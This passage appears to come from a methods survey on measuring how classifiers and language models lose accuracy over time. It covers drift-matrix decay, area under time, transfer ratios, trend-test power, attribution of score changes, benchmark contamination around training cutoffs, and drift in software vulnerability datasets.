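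The spam filters score 87 in-distribution and 82 on future data, so decay is 5 points. Only 3.3 of those points come from the gap. The other 1.7 arise because the future cells contain more of the harder years. Three of the six future cells use test mail from 2019 and none uses test mail from 2016, whereas the diagonal uses each year once. Subtracting each future cell from the diagonal cell in its column, which has the same test year, and averaging the differences gives 3.3.

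A dataset with more periods will show more decay even if its models lose accuracy at the same yearly rate, because the average gap among its future cells is larger. With K equally spaced periods, that average is (K + 1)/3 periods, which is 1.7 for four periods and 7 for twenty.

Holzinger and Colletti also plot average accuracy against the length of the gap. In the invented matrix, average accuracy is 87, 84, 81 and 78 for gaps of zero to three years. It falls by three points per year, although the gap itself accounts for only two. Only the oldest filter tested on the newest mail has the longest gap, so the right-hand end of the curve depends on very few cells.

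### Area under time

Research on malware more often uses the area under time (AUT), which Pendlebury and colleagues introduced. They train a model once, test it on N successive periods, and calculate

AUT(f, N) = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})]/2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

where f(x_k) is the score in the k-th test period, usually F1. This is the area under the score curve by the trapezoidal rule, divided by the length of the curve. It equals the average height of the curve, with the first and last periods counting half as much as the others. Scores of 0.86, 0.82 and 0.78 give an AUT of 0.82.

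Pendlebury and colleagues calculate each score from that period's data alone. Calculating it from all the test data so far gives a smoother curve, but earlier successes make a late collapse look smaller.

AUT combines the level of performance and its change over time into one number, so a high AUT shows that a model did well on average over the test periods, but not whether it decayed. A model that scores 0.6 in every period has an AUT of 0.6, and so does a model that falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.3 or climbs in a straight line from 0.3 to 0.9.

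AUT alone can miss differences that matter when choosing a model. Pendlebury and colleagues compared a deep-learning detector with a simpler linear one over 24 months. The deep-learning detector had the higher AUT, 0.64 against 0.58, but the linear one did better in the first few months. A company that retrained every quarter might reasonably prefer the linear detector. Reporting the first and last scores along with the AUT would show this difference.

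AUT also gives a month with 50 apps the same weight as a month with 5,000. Chow and colleagues found that one widely used dataset had only 75 apps in December 2016. Leaving out that month raised one detector's AUT from 0.46 to 0.49. Because of this equal weighting, *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) replaces AUT with a mean F1 weighted by the number of examples in each period.

Weighting reduces the influence of small, noisy periods, but it can hide decay when the amount of data shrinks over time. If a detector has an F1 of 0.9 on 9,000 apps in the first period and 0.3 on 1,000 apps in the second, the weighted mean is 0.84 and the AUT is 0.60. Neither number measures decline, because the weighted mean summarizes performance across apps and the AUT summarizes it across periods.

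AUT values are comparable only if they use the same score and the same test periods. The malware paper *SEED* (2026), which is unrelated to the drift detector of that name, calculates AUT from the area under the precision–recall curve instead of F1. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that ranked detectors by AUT over four test rounds, so the two middle rounds had two thirds of the weight.

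### Comparing an old model with a new one

Iovine and colleagues designed their metrics to separate an outdated model from harder data. They start from a ratio, the temporal transfer ratio:

g(t,τ) = A(t,τ)/A(τ,τ)

Here A(t,τ) is the accuracy of a model trained at time t and tested at time τ. The denominator is the accuracy of the oracle, a model trained at the time of the test. If the older model does better than the oracle, the ratio is set to 1. For the 2016 spam filter, the ratios in the next three years are 86/88, 82/86 and 78/84, or 0.98, 0.95 and 0.93. Three other metrics also build on these accuracies.

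The temporal adaptation score (TAS) is the model's average accuracy over the following periods divided by the oracle's over the same periods. For the 2016 filter it is 82/86, or 0.95. Iovine and colleagues give a real example from a set of American school portraits. Around 1970, one model's accuracy was 99% on portraits from its training period and 77% on later ones, but its TAS was about 90%. This implies that models trained on the later years averaged about 86%, so more than half of the 22-point difference came from the later portraits being harder to classify.

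The stability horizon is the largest number of periods h for which g(t,t+h) is at least some chosen level δ. With δ = 0.94, the 2016 filter has a stability horizon of two years. Because the formula takes the largest h that qualifies, a model that drops below δ and later recovers counts as stable throughout. The smallest h for which g(t,t+h) is below δ shows when a model first becomes unreliable.

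The drift horizon is meant to show when a decline becomes statistically evident. It keeps a running total C of changes in accuracy, which starts at zero. If d_h is the size of the difference between the model's accuracy after h periods and its initial accuracy, the total after h periods is

C_h = max(0, C_{h−1} + d_h − ε)

The drift horizon is the first h at which the total C_h exceeds a threshold λ. The tolerance ε filters out small fluctuations. With ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.15, C_h for the 2016 filter is 0.02 after one year, 0.08 after two and 0.18 after three, so its drift horizon is three years.

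The drift horizon has more serious problems than the other metrics. It compares the model's accuracy with its initial accuracy rather than with the oracle's, so harder test data count as drift. It uses absolute changes, so improvements also count as drift. The researcher chooses the threshold λ by hand, without tying it to a false alarm rate, so a change that exceeds λ is not necessarily statistically significant.

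In an experiment on satellite images, Iovine and colleagues found average drift horizons of 6.0 to 6.7 years for six learning methods. They interpreted this as a common limit on how long adaptation works, but the length of the record is a likelier explanation. They could follow each model for only six years, and recorded a horizon of 7 whenever a model did not cross the threshold. They list yearly values for only one method, and eight of the ten are 7. Another method's accuracy fell from 16.2% in the training period to 6.9% on later images, but its average drift horizon was still 6.3 years.

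TAS and the stability horizon depend on the quality of the oracle. A method that learns poorly from current data has a low denominator, so its ratio can stay high even if it is inaccurate throughout. In the same experiment, the method with the highest TAS was less accurate on both current and future images than simple fine-tuning. The ratios are therefore best reported alongside the accuracies.

### Rates of decline

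A slope gives the rate of decline directly. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) uses the Theil–Sen slope of monthly F1, which is the median of the slopes between every pair of months. A few unusual months therefore have little effect on it. For scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.60, the Theil–Sen slope is −0.02 per month, while an ordinary least-squares line has a slope of −0.064 because of the last score. Discounting that last month is reasonable if it was a fluke, but not if it was the start of a collapse.

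Models can rank differently by slope than by average performance. Herzog and colleagues tested detectors on Android apps spanning 30 months. One detector had an average F1 of 43.5% and lost 0.93 points per month, while another lost 0.81 points per month but averaged 38.3%.

These detectors received 400 newly labelled apps every month, so their slopes measure how well regular updates kept up with changes in the apps, not how quickly a detector would decline without updates. The slopes also reflect any change in how hard the apps were to classify.

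Herzog and colleagues trained every detector five times with different random seeds, and F1 declined every time. Randomness in training is therefore unlikely to have caused the decline. However, all the runs used apps from the same 30 months, so they count as one observation of how apps changed.

### The Kendall and Mann–Kendall tests

Even if a model's underlying performance stays the same, a line fitted to a few noisy scores will rarely be flat. Kendall's test is a common way to check for a trend. It measures whether two quantities tend to increase together, and is called the Mann–Kendall test when one of them is time.

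The test compares the scores in every pair of periods, using only whether the later score is higher or lower. S is the number of pairs in which the later score is higher minus the number in which it is lower. Kendall's tau is S divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 for a decline at every step to 1 for a rise at every step. If there is no trend and the scores are independent, every ordering of the scores is equally likely, so the p-value is the share of orderings with a trend at least as strong as the observed one.

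Five periods give ten pairs and 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orderings. Only one ordering is a perfect decline and one a perfect rise, so the two-sided p-value for a perfect decline is 2/120, or about 0.017.

If the scores are 0.80, 0.78, 0.79, 0.75 and 0.72, nine pairs show a fall and one, from 0.78 to 0.79, shows a rise, so tau is −0.8. Swapping one neighbouring pair in a perfect decline gives four orderings with this tau. Including the perfect decline, five of the 120 possible orderings show a fall at least this strong, and another five show a rise at least as strong. The p-value is therefore 10/120, or about 0.083, so the decline is not significant at the usual 0.05 level even though the score fell by eight points.

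The test uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences, so scores of 0.800, 0.799, 0.798, 0.797 and 0.796 give a significant result even though the total fall is only 0.004.

A one-sided test, which looks only for decline, would give a p-value of 5/120, or about 0.042, for the sequence with one pair out of place. This test is reasonable if the researcher chooses it before seeing the scores. Software may use a normal approximation instead of counting orderings. Without a correction for small samples, the approximation gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.050 for this sequence, while the exact value is 0.083.

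More periods make the test much less demanding, as the exact counts in the next table show.

| Test periods | Pairs | Pairs that may be out of order with two-sided p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | Significance is impossible, since a perfect decline gives p = 0.083 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 |
| 7 | 21 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 11 |

### How often five periods would reveal a real decline

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. With five periods, the two-sided Mann–Kendall test is significant only if every score is lower than the one before it or every score is higher, so its power to detect a decline is essentially the probability that the scores fall every time. The table gives this probability when the true score falls by the same amount each period and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. The last column gives the power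 of a test that fits a straight line to the five scores, using the known standard error of each one.

| True fall per period | Power of Mann–Kendall | Power of a straight-line test |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard error | 7% | 35% |
| 1 standard error | 25% | 89% |
| 2 standard errors | 70% | Over 99% |

For example, if a spam filter is about 90% accurate and is tested on 900 emails per period, its measured accuracy has a standard error of one percentage point. If its true accuracy falls by one point per period, it will be four points lower in the fifth period than in the first. The Mann–Kendall test would miss this decline in three out of four such experiments.

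A non-significant trend over a few periods is weak evidence of stability. Researchers have applied a Kendall test to as few as five periods of software vulnerability data, where it could have found a significant trend only if the values rose or fell at every step.

### What a stronger test needs

The simplest improvement is to include more periods. A longer record helps most because it adds data and lengthens the gap over which decay can build up. Cutting the same record into thinner slices helps less because each score becomes noisier. Neighbouring slices are also more likely to share spam campaigns or malware families, which makes their scores dependent and can cause the Mann–Kendall test to give significant results too often.

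A confidence interval for each period provides information that the Mann–Kendall test discards. This is why the straight-line test in the example has 89% power rather than 25%. However, the calculation treats sampling error as the only source of variation. If some periods are harder than others, the differences in difficulty may produce a false positive in the straight-line test. Using the differences within each column of a drift matrix removes the variation in test difficulty, but each difference includes the sampling error of two scores.

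Repeating the test from several start dates shows whether a result depends on one lucky split. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on each year from 2014 to 2017 and calculated the AUT for the following year. On one dataset, the detector Drebin had AUTs of 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80, and the detector MalScan had 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. A researcher who used only the last split would have picked MalScan, which did worse than Drebin on the other three. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over all splits, which are 0.72 and 0.06 for Drebin and 0.56 and 0.16 for MalScan.

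These numbers measure consistency between start dates, not decay, because every test covers only the year after training. Measuring decay would require testing each model over several years and comparing the slopes of performance over time. The models would still share some test years, so four start dates would provide less evidence than four separate datasets.

Finally, the researcher should state in advance the smallest decay that would matter. In the spam example, with five periods and a standard error of one point, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is the estimate plus or minus about 0.6 points per period. If the estimated slope is zero, the data rule out a loss of one point per period but not a loss of 0.3 points. That might be good enough for someone who retrains the filter every few periods, but someone who plans to leave it running for twenty periods could still lose six points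 and would need more data before calling it stable.

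## Finding out why a score changed

A model can score lower on later data because positives have become rarer, because different kinds of input are arriving, or because the correct labels have changed. A pretrained language model's training data may also have included the answers to the older test questions, which would make its earlier scores too high. Retraining helps with only some of these problems, so it matters which one caused the fall.

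### Rarer positives

Suppose a malware detector has a recall of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.02. Given 500 malicious and 500 harmless apps, it flags 250 of the malicious ones and 10 of the harmless ones, so its precision is 96% and its F1 is about 0.66. Given 50 malicious and 950 harmless apps, it flags 25 of the malicious ones and 19 of the harmless ones. Precision drops to 57% and F1 to 0.53, although the detector has not changed.

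If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

F1 = 2πr / [π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f]

This detector's F1 can't exceed 2r/(1 + r), where r is recall, or 0.67, so it hardly changes while malware makes up more than half of the apps. F1 falls quickly as malware becomes rare, reaching 0.29 when 1% of apps are malware.

The effect is much larger for a detector that flags many harmless apps. Pendlebury and colleagues tested their Android malware detectors on a set that was 10% malware, then removed harmless apps until it was 90% malware. One detector's F1 rose only from 0.32 to 0.33. When they trained the same detector on a set that was 90% malware, which makes false positives more common, the same change to the test set raised its F1 from 0.30 to 0.96. Recall stayed the same because removing harmless apps didn't change the malware in the test set.

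To check for this cause, a researcher can report recall and the false positive rate for each period, or use the formula to recalculate every period's F1 at one fixed prevalence. If the recalculated F1 stays level, prevalence explains the fall. Both checks are useful for datasets such as LAMDA, where the share of malware changes from year to year.

Prati and de Faria instead use a linear approximation, multiplying the change in prevalence by the slope of the metric. This works for small changes, but in the example the slope of F1 at a prevalence of 50% is only 0.035, so the approximation gives a fall of only 0.016 from the change in prevalence, when the actual fall is 0.126.

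Recall and the false positive rate can change even when the detector does not, so a change in either rate needs its own explanation. For example, recall rises if a malware family that the detector easily recognises becomes more common.

### A different mix or different labels

Suppose a spam filter handles two kinds of mail, A and B. In the older period, A makes up 80% of the mail and B 20%, and the filter gets 10% of A and 40% of B wrong. In the newer period, A and B each make up half the mail, and the filter gets 20% of A and 40% of B wrong. The total error rate has risen from 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30.

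One can divide the rise of 0.14 between the two changes by making them one at a time. Changing the mix first gives an overall error rate of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, and changing the error rate on A first gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24.

| Order | Rise due to the mix | Rise due to more errors on A |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Errors first | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The two answers differ by 0.03, which is the fall in A's share (0.3) times the rise in its error rate (0.1). Doubling the error rate on A raises the overall error by less once A is less common. Both orders are valid, so a researcher should report both or average them. The average, known as the Shapley value, attributes 0.075 to the change in mix and 0.065 to the change in error rates.

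The rise in errors on A looks like conditional drift, but it could be another change of mix. Say A consists of newsletters, with an error rate of 5%, and invoices, with an error rate of 25%. If invoices grow from a quarter of A to three quarters, the error rate on A rises from 10% to 20% without any email needing a different label. Finer groups reduce this problem, but more of them will occur in only one period.

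### Comparing the periods on shared inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing labels only on inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of input x in the older and newer periods, and let R_old(x) and R_new(x) be the model's expected loss on that input under each period's labels. They define a shared distribution S with density proportional to

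p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

This is high only where both p and q are high. The change in average loss then splits into three parts, where E is the average over the distribution in its subscript:

- Familiar but harder inputs: E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old]
- Changed labels: E_S[R_new] − E_S[R_old]
- Rare or new inputs: E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new]

The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts add up to the whole change. For the spam filter, S is 68% A and 32% B, and the parts are 0.035, 0.068 and 0.037. The first and third parts come from the changed mix and total 0.072, which is between the two answers in the table. Other definitions of S would divide the rise a little differently, but Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on the definition.

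To estimate the parts, they train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as in a two-sample test. If the samples are the same size, they weight each old example in proportion to the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new example in proportion to the probability that it is old. An example therefore counts for little if the classifier confidently and correctly identifies it as old or new. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they attributed to each part.

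| Trained on → tested on | Familiar but harder inputs | Changed labels | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment: West Virginia → Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment: people up to 25 → all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Employment: too many people up to 25 → all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images: before 2013 → 2016 onwards | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| The same images, with features trained to look alike | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

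The employment rows use US census records from a single year. Cai and colleagues constructed these shifts so that they would know why the score changed. In the first row, they withheld each person's education. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people with similar values in the remaining columns are not equally likely to have a job in the two states. The method correctly attributed most of the loss to changed labels, and adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

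In the second row, training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the third, giving more weight to the older people already in the training set raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Reweighting was enough without collecting more data, even though most of the loss in that row was attributed to rare or new inputs.

Only the satellite rows involve a change over time, and the mix of regions changed as well. An ordinary land-use classifier scored 7.4 points lower on the later images, and none of that drop came from changed labels.

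The method works for losses averaged over examples, such as the error rate, but not directly for F1. It fails if the two periods have no inputs in common. The label part covers only shared inputs, so a new labelling rule for a new kind of input would count as an effect of rare or new inputs. Noisier labels would count as changed labels, although they make the later data harder for every model, including a newly trained one.

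### Why a small divergence does not guarantee a small loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can do on new data. For a two-label task and a model h from a class of models H,

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d + λ

where ε_old and ε_new are error rates in the two periods. The divergence d compares inputs only. For any two models in H, take the share of old inputs on which they disagree and the share of new inputs on which they disagree. The largest possible difference between those shares, doubled, is d. The last term, λ, is the lowest value of ε_old + ε_new that any single model in H can achieve.

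To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most d/2 more often on new data than on old data. On old data they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at most ε_old(h) + ε_old(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

A researcher can estimate ε_old and d without new labels, but estimating λ requires them. In the earlier example where the user swaps the labels of "lottery" and "meeting" emails, ε_old and d are both zero. Any filter that classifies an email correctly under the old labels misclassifies it under the new ones, so λ is 1. The bound therefore allows an error rate of 100%, which is the old filter's actual error rate in the new period.

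The bound is only an upper limit, so a large divergence doesn't necessarily mean a large loss either. In the example where a software update renames the filler in every email, the inputs differ greatly, but a filter that ignores filler makes no mistakes.

This matters for methods that try to cope with drift by making the periods look alike. One such method, the domain adversarial neural network (DANN), learns features that are useful for the task but make it hard to tell which period an image came from. Its results are in the last row of the satellite results. With DANN, the two parts of the loss due to inputs shrank from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss due to changed labels grew from zero to 5.3 points. DANN was no more accurate on the later images than the ordinary classifier.

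Both satellite rows use the same images and labels but different features. Images with similar DANN features were less likely to have the same label in both periods. In terms of the bound, reducing d can increase λ. A finding of conditional drift therefore depends on how the researcher represents the inputs.

### Test material in the training data

Contamination can affect test questions from before a language model's knowledge cutoff, which is roughly the date its knowledge ends. Suppose a model can work out 60% of questions and has memorised the answers to half of the questions from before its cutoff, including half of those it can't work out. It will score 80% on the older questions and 60% on newer ones. The model's ability is constant and the 60% score measures it accurately, but the drop looks like performance decay.

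Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found direct evidence that models memorise tests. Some base models, which have had no training after pretraining, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When these examples earned no credit, some models' scores fell substantially and the models' ranking changed. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a score designed to measure how much a model relies on memorised text, separately from its accuracy. On benchmarks with a new edition every year, the median of this score was 5 to 15 points lower for each of six models on editions from after the model's training cutoff.

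More often, researchers split the test set by date and look for a drop in scores on the newer part. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, did this with 100 vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. They gave the models the files developers had changed to fix each flaw and asked which methods, or blocks of code, needed fixing. They then compared results on the 81 flaws made public before 2023 with results on the 19 from 2023 onwards.

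| Model | Stated cutoff | F1 before 2023 | F1 from 2023 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.051 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Every model did worse on the later flaws, but Dozono and colleagues call the result inconclusive. With only 19 later cases, a recall of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The researchers tested precision, recall and F1 for each model, making 15 tests in total. Three gave a p-value below 0.05, but none would pass a Bonferroni correction.

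The larger problem is that Dozono and colleagues split the data at January 2023, at least nine months before any model's cutoff. Only one of the 19 later flaws dates from 2024. The Claude models' training data could therefore include reports of nearly all of them, and the other models' training data could include reports of many. Dozono and colleagues add that vulnerable code may have been public for years before anyone reported the flaw, and that developers may have used language models to write some of the newer code.

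They also tested the models on 35 flaws from Teamscale, a commercial program with private source code. F1 was about 20 points lower on average than on the open-source flaws. The mix of flaw types doesn't explain the gap. Teamscale has a larger share of access-control flaws, but the gap was 27 points among those alone. Teamscale's code could still be harder to analyse for other reasons, since it all comes from one program.

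### Results from dated benchmarks

Some benchmarks date every question so that researchers can test a model only on material from after its training cutoff. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), a well-known early example, collects programming-contest problems. One DeepSeek base model scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 but about 0% on those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems from after its cutoff.

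Memorisation is a likely explanation because scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, were fairly stable over the same months, and several other models showed no drastic change on LeetCode. If LeetCode problems had generally become harder, those models' scores should have fallen too.

Results from 2026 are less clear. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases from after their cutoff than on the whole dataset, but the largest fall was 3.99%. The whole dataset includes the later cases, so this comparison understates the difference between earlier and later cases.

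Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, tested agents on crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. On its first attempt, Gemini 3 Pro stopped 78.4% of crashes that developers had fixed by the end of January 2025, its cutoff, and 72.2% of those fixed later. Its patch matched the developer's for 15.6% of the earlier crashes and 13.0% of the later ones. With ten attempts, the match rates rose to 33.0% and 26.3%. Huang and colleagues describe this advantage as up to 25%, which is a relative difference. The percentages imply 218 earlier and 316 later bugs, so each of the three gaps is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

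Other tests found no clear drop. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports no visible decline on recent editions. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, compares tasks of similar difficulty from before and after the cutoff. An agent using o4-mini scored lower on newer easy tasks (42.1) than on older ones (64.6), but higher on newer hard tasks (20.1) than on older ones (12.2). With 40 tasks in all, these differences could easily be due to chance.

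*InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden drop in six models' scores on programming problems as the starting year of the test set advanced. However, each score averages all problems from the starting year onwards, which would smooth out a sudden drop. If a model scored 80% for each year from 2020 to 2023 and 60% for 2024 and 2025, the averages for starting years 2020 to 2025 would be 73%, 72%, 70%, 67%, 60% and 60%.

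A model can also be contaminated without showing a drop, because it could have solved the problems anyway. *BenchChecker* (2026) compares results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with and without the contaminated cases. The share of bugs solved differed by 42.5% for models from 2023 and by 5.2% for models from 2025.

### Testing models with different cutoffs

A lower score after the cutoff could also mean that the later questions are harder. Researchers can check by giving the same dated questions to models with different cutoffs. Suppose a model whose training data ends in 2023 scores 70% on problems from 2023 and 50% on problems from 2024. Another model, whose training data ends in 2025, scores 75% and 67%. Both sets of problems are older than the second model's cutoff, so its eight-point fall suggests that the 2024 problems are harder. The remaining 12 points of the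 first model's 20-point fall are an estimate of the effect of its cutoff.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses this design on LiveCodeBench. It compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, whose cutoffs are later than the newest problem. Huang and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because the two models they tested on data from before and after the cutoff, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have the same published cutoff, January 2025.

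The control can also be an older model that has seen none of the answers. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It compares recent models with four Qwen2.5 models that predate the questions used in the comparison. Between the first and last four months of each recent model's test window, accuracy fell by 50.2 points for GPT-6 Astra and 10.1 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 3.9 points for the controls in both comparisons.

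Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows why a control is needed. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to forecast companies' quarterly earnings from documents available before each quarter began. Its average error, measured relative to the share price, more than doubled for quarters whose results came out after its knowledge cutoff. The error of the control, an older Qwen2.5 model, grew by about as much, so the later quarters were probably harder to forecast. Without the control, the increase would have looked like an effect of the cutoff. When Sol was asked to recall the earnings from memory, its success rate fell from 87% before the cutoff to 31% after it, a drop 47 points larger than the control's.

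A control can reveal a change in difficulty only if its score depends on difficulty. On the multiple-choice questions, the Qwen2.5 models averaged about 25%, which is what guessing would give. They would score about the same on easier or harder questions, so their small fall is weak evidence that the difficulty was constant. A newer control that has memorised nearly all the answers has a similar problem, because its score would stay near the maximum even if the difficulty changed.

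The comparison also assumes that harder questions affect both models equally. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), nine models scored between 6 and 24 points lower on puzzles from after the cutoff than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier, and some of the weaker models had the largest drops. Those models may have relied more on memory for the old puzzles, or the new puzzles may be harder, especially for weak models. With 56 new puzzles, only the three largest drops exceed two standard errors.

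Cutoff dates are uncertain too. Li and colleagues estimated the month when each model's accuracy reached its lower level. For Sol this was June 2026, four months after OpenAI's stated cutoff. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was February 2025, which matches Anthropic's date for reliable knowledge, although the training data runs to July 2025. The decline can also be gradual, which leaves no single cutoff date. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy started to fall in October 2025 and reached its lower level in June 2026.

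Even with exact dates and a good control, the comparison can't distinguish memorised answers from up-to-date knowledge. Training data with a later cutoff may include the answers to last year's medical cases, but it may also include information about last year's new treatments. An older model trained without that information is affected by real drift. *LiveMedBench* offers both contamination and outdated knowledge as explanations for its results.

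One way to separate them is to alter the questions so that a memorised answer is less useful. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) compares scores on original programming problems with scores on annotated versions of them, and treats a drop as a sign of leakage. On an older set of problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 35% of the originals and 22% of the annotated versions. On a set of problems from January 2025 onward, it solved 29% of the originals and 31% of the annotated versions. Gemini 3 Flash, which has the same nominal cutoff, did worse on the annotated versions than on the originals in both sets.

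## Software vulnerability datasets: small token shifts and no clear decay

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Researchers train classifiers to find these flaws in functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program. Programming habits and the flaws people look for change over time, so an old classifier might do badly on new code. Croft and colleagues checked for this by comparing older code with newer code and by testing a model on later data. They found no evidence in either test that drift was a problem.

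They studied three dated datasets of C and C++ functions, which differ mainly in where the labels come from:

- Big-Vul starts from public vulnerability reports and follows their links to the fixes. If a fix changed a function, the earlier version counts as vulnerable. The other functions in the same files count as non-vulnerable.
- Devign's creators searched two projects for security fixes by keyword, then checked the fixes by hand.
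- D2A relies on a static analysis tool, which looks for suspicious code without running it. A warning that disappears after a bug fix counts as a vulnerability.

The next table gives the main results for each dataset. The MCC scores are for LineVul, a detector built on a language model for code, and come from random splits.

| | Big-Vul | Devign | D2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 188,636 | 27,318 | 1,295,623 |
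| Share labelled vulnerable | 5.8% | 45.6% | 1.4% |
| One minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between older and newer halves | 0.761 | 0.811 | 0.844 |
| Correct labels in a sample of 70 "vulnerable" functions | 54% | 80% | 29% |
| Functions with no near-copy under the same label | 83% | 90% | 2% |
| MCC with copies of training functions in the test set | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.774 |
| MCC without those copies | 0.829 | 0.244 | 0.141 |

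### Comparing older and newer code

Croft and colleagues sorted each dataset by the date of the vulnerability report or fix, cut it in half, and compared how often each token occurred in the two halves. They scored similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a higher number means less change. They described the scores as relatively high and unlikely to indicate drift, but gave no cut-off for drift.

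The underlying divergences are 0.239 for Big-Vul, 0.189 for Devign and 0.156 for D2A. The paper does not specify whether these values are divergences in bits or the square roots of such divergences. A value of 0.239 is equivalent to replacing 24% of the code with tokens that never appeared before if it is in bits, but only 6% if it is a square root.

The paper also doesn't report how much divergence to expect by chance. The true shifts are probably smaller than the reported ones, which favours the researchers' conclusion, but only a permutation test that shuffles whole projects could show whether they exceed chance. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, supplies 36% of the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul. If most of them fall in the same half, the divergence partly measures how Chromium's code differs from other projects' code.

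Other features of the comparison could hide change. Cutting a dataset in half dilutes recent changes by averaging them with older code. D2A also contains an average of 57 copies of each distinct function, partly because its creators scanned many versions of the same code. Copies that land in both halves make the halves look alike, which may be why D2A has the smallest divergence of the three. Conditional drift would not show up in token frequencies.

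### The time-split test

For the second test, Croft and colleagues sorted each dataset by date and divided it into ten equal parts. They trained LineVul on the four oldest parts, tuned it on the fifth and tested it on each of the other five. They used Kendall's test to check whether precision, recall or MCC fell as the test data got newer, and found no significant decrease.

Kendall's test has little power with only five test periods. If Big-Vul's vulnerable functions are spread evenly, each part contains about 1,090 of them. LineVul's recall on a random split was about 77%. At that recall, an estimate from 1,090 functions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If recall really fell by 1.3 points from each part to the next, or about five points over the five test parts, the test would miss the decline about three times in four. If recall fell twice as fast, the test would still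 miss the decline about 30% of the time.

These figures are optimistic because the calculation treats functions as independent. One fix often changes several functions, which tend to be similarly easy or hard to recognise, so the real scores are noisier.

Averaging several training runs could help a little by reducing the randomness that comes from training. Croft and colleagues ran their random-split experiments five times but don't specify how many runs went into the trend test. More runs would not add test periods, because every run would be tested on the same five sets of functions.

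A trend test on the five later parts also can't detect a drop that happens before the first of them. LineVul had an MCC of 0.83 on a random split of Big-Vul. If it scored 0.40 on every later part, its MCC would have fallen by about half, but Kendall's test would find no trend. The paper reports neither the scores for the five parts nor a score on held-out functions from the training period, so readers can't check for such a drop.

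### Copies and wrong labels

Croft and colleagues examined one fault at a time and left the others in the data. They acknowledge this limitation, which matters a great deal for the time-split test.

Copies are the most serious problem in D2A. When the researchers removed test functions that had near-copies in the training set, LineVul's MCC fell from 0.774 to 0.141 and its recall fell from 63% to 5%. Nearly all the vulnerabilities it had found were therefore near-copies of functions it had trained on. This was a random split, and a time split may put fewer copies on both sides. But many of D2A's copies come from successive versions of the same program, so some would probably remain and could hide a decline in performance on new code.

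D2A also has contradictory labels. Nearly half of its entries have an exact copy with the opposite label. LineVul had an MCC of zero when trained on this data, and 0.748 after the researchers removed the contradictions.

Without the copies, LineVul performs poorly on D2A, and its MCC on Devign was below 0.3 even with them. Stable scores this low are weak evidence that a detector ages well, because they have little room to fall. Big-Vul is the better test, since LineVul's score there was high and removing copies made almost no difference.

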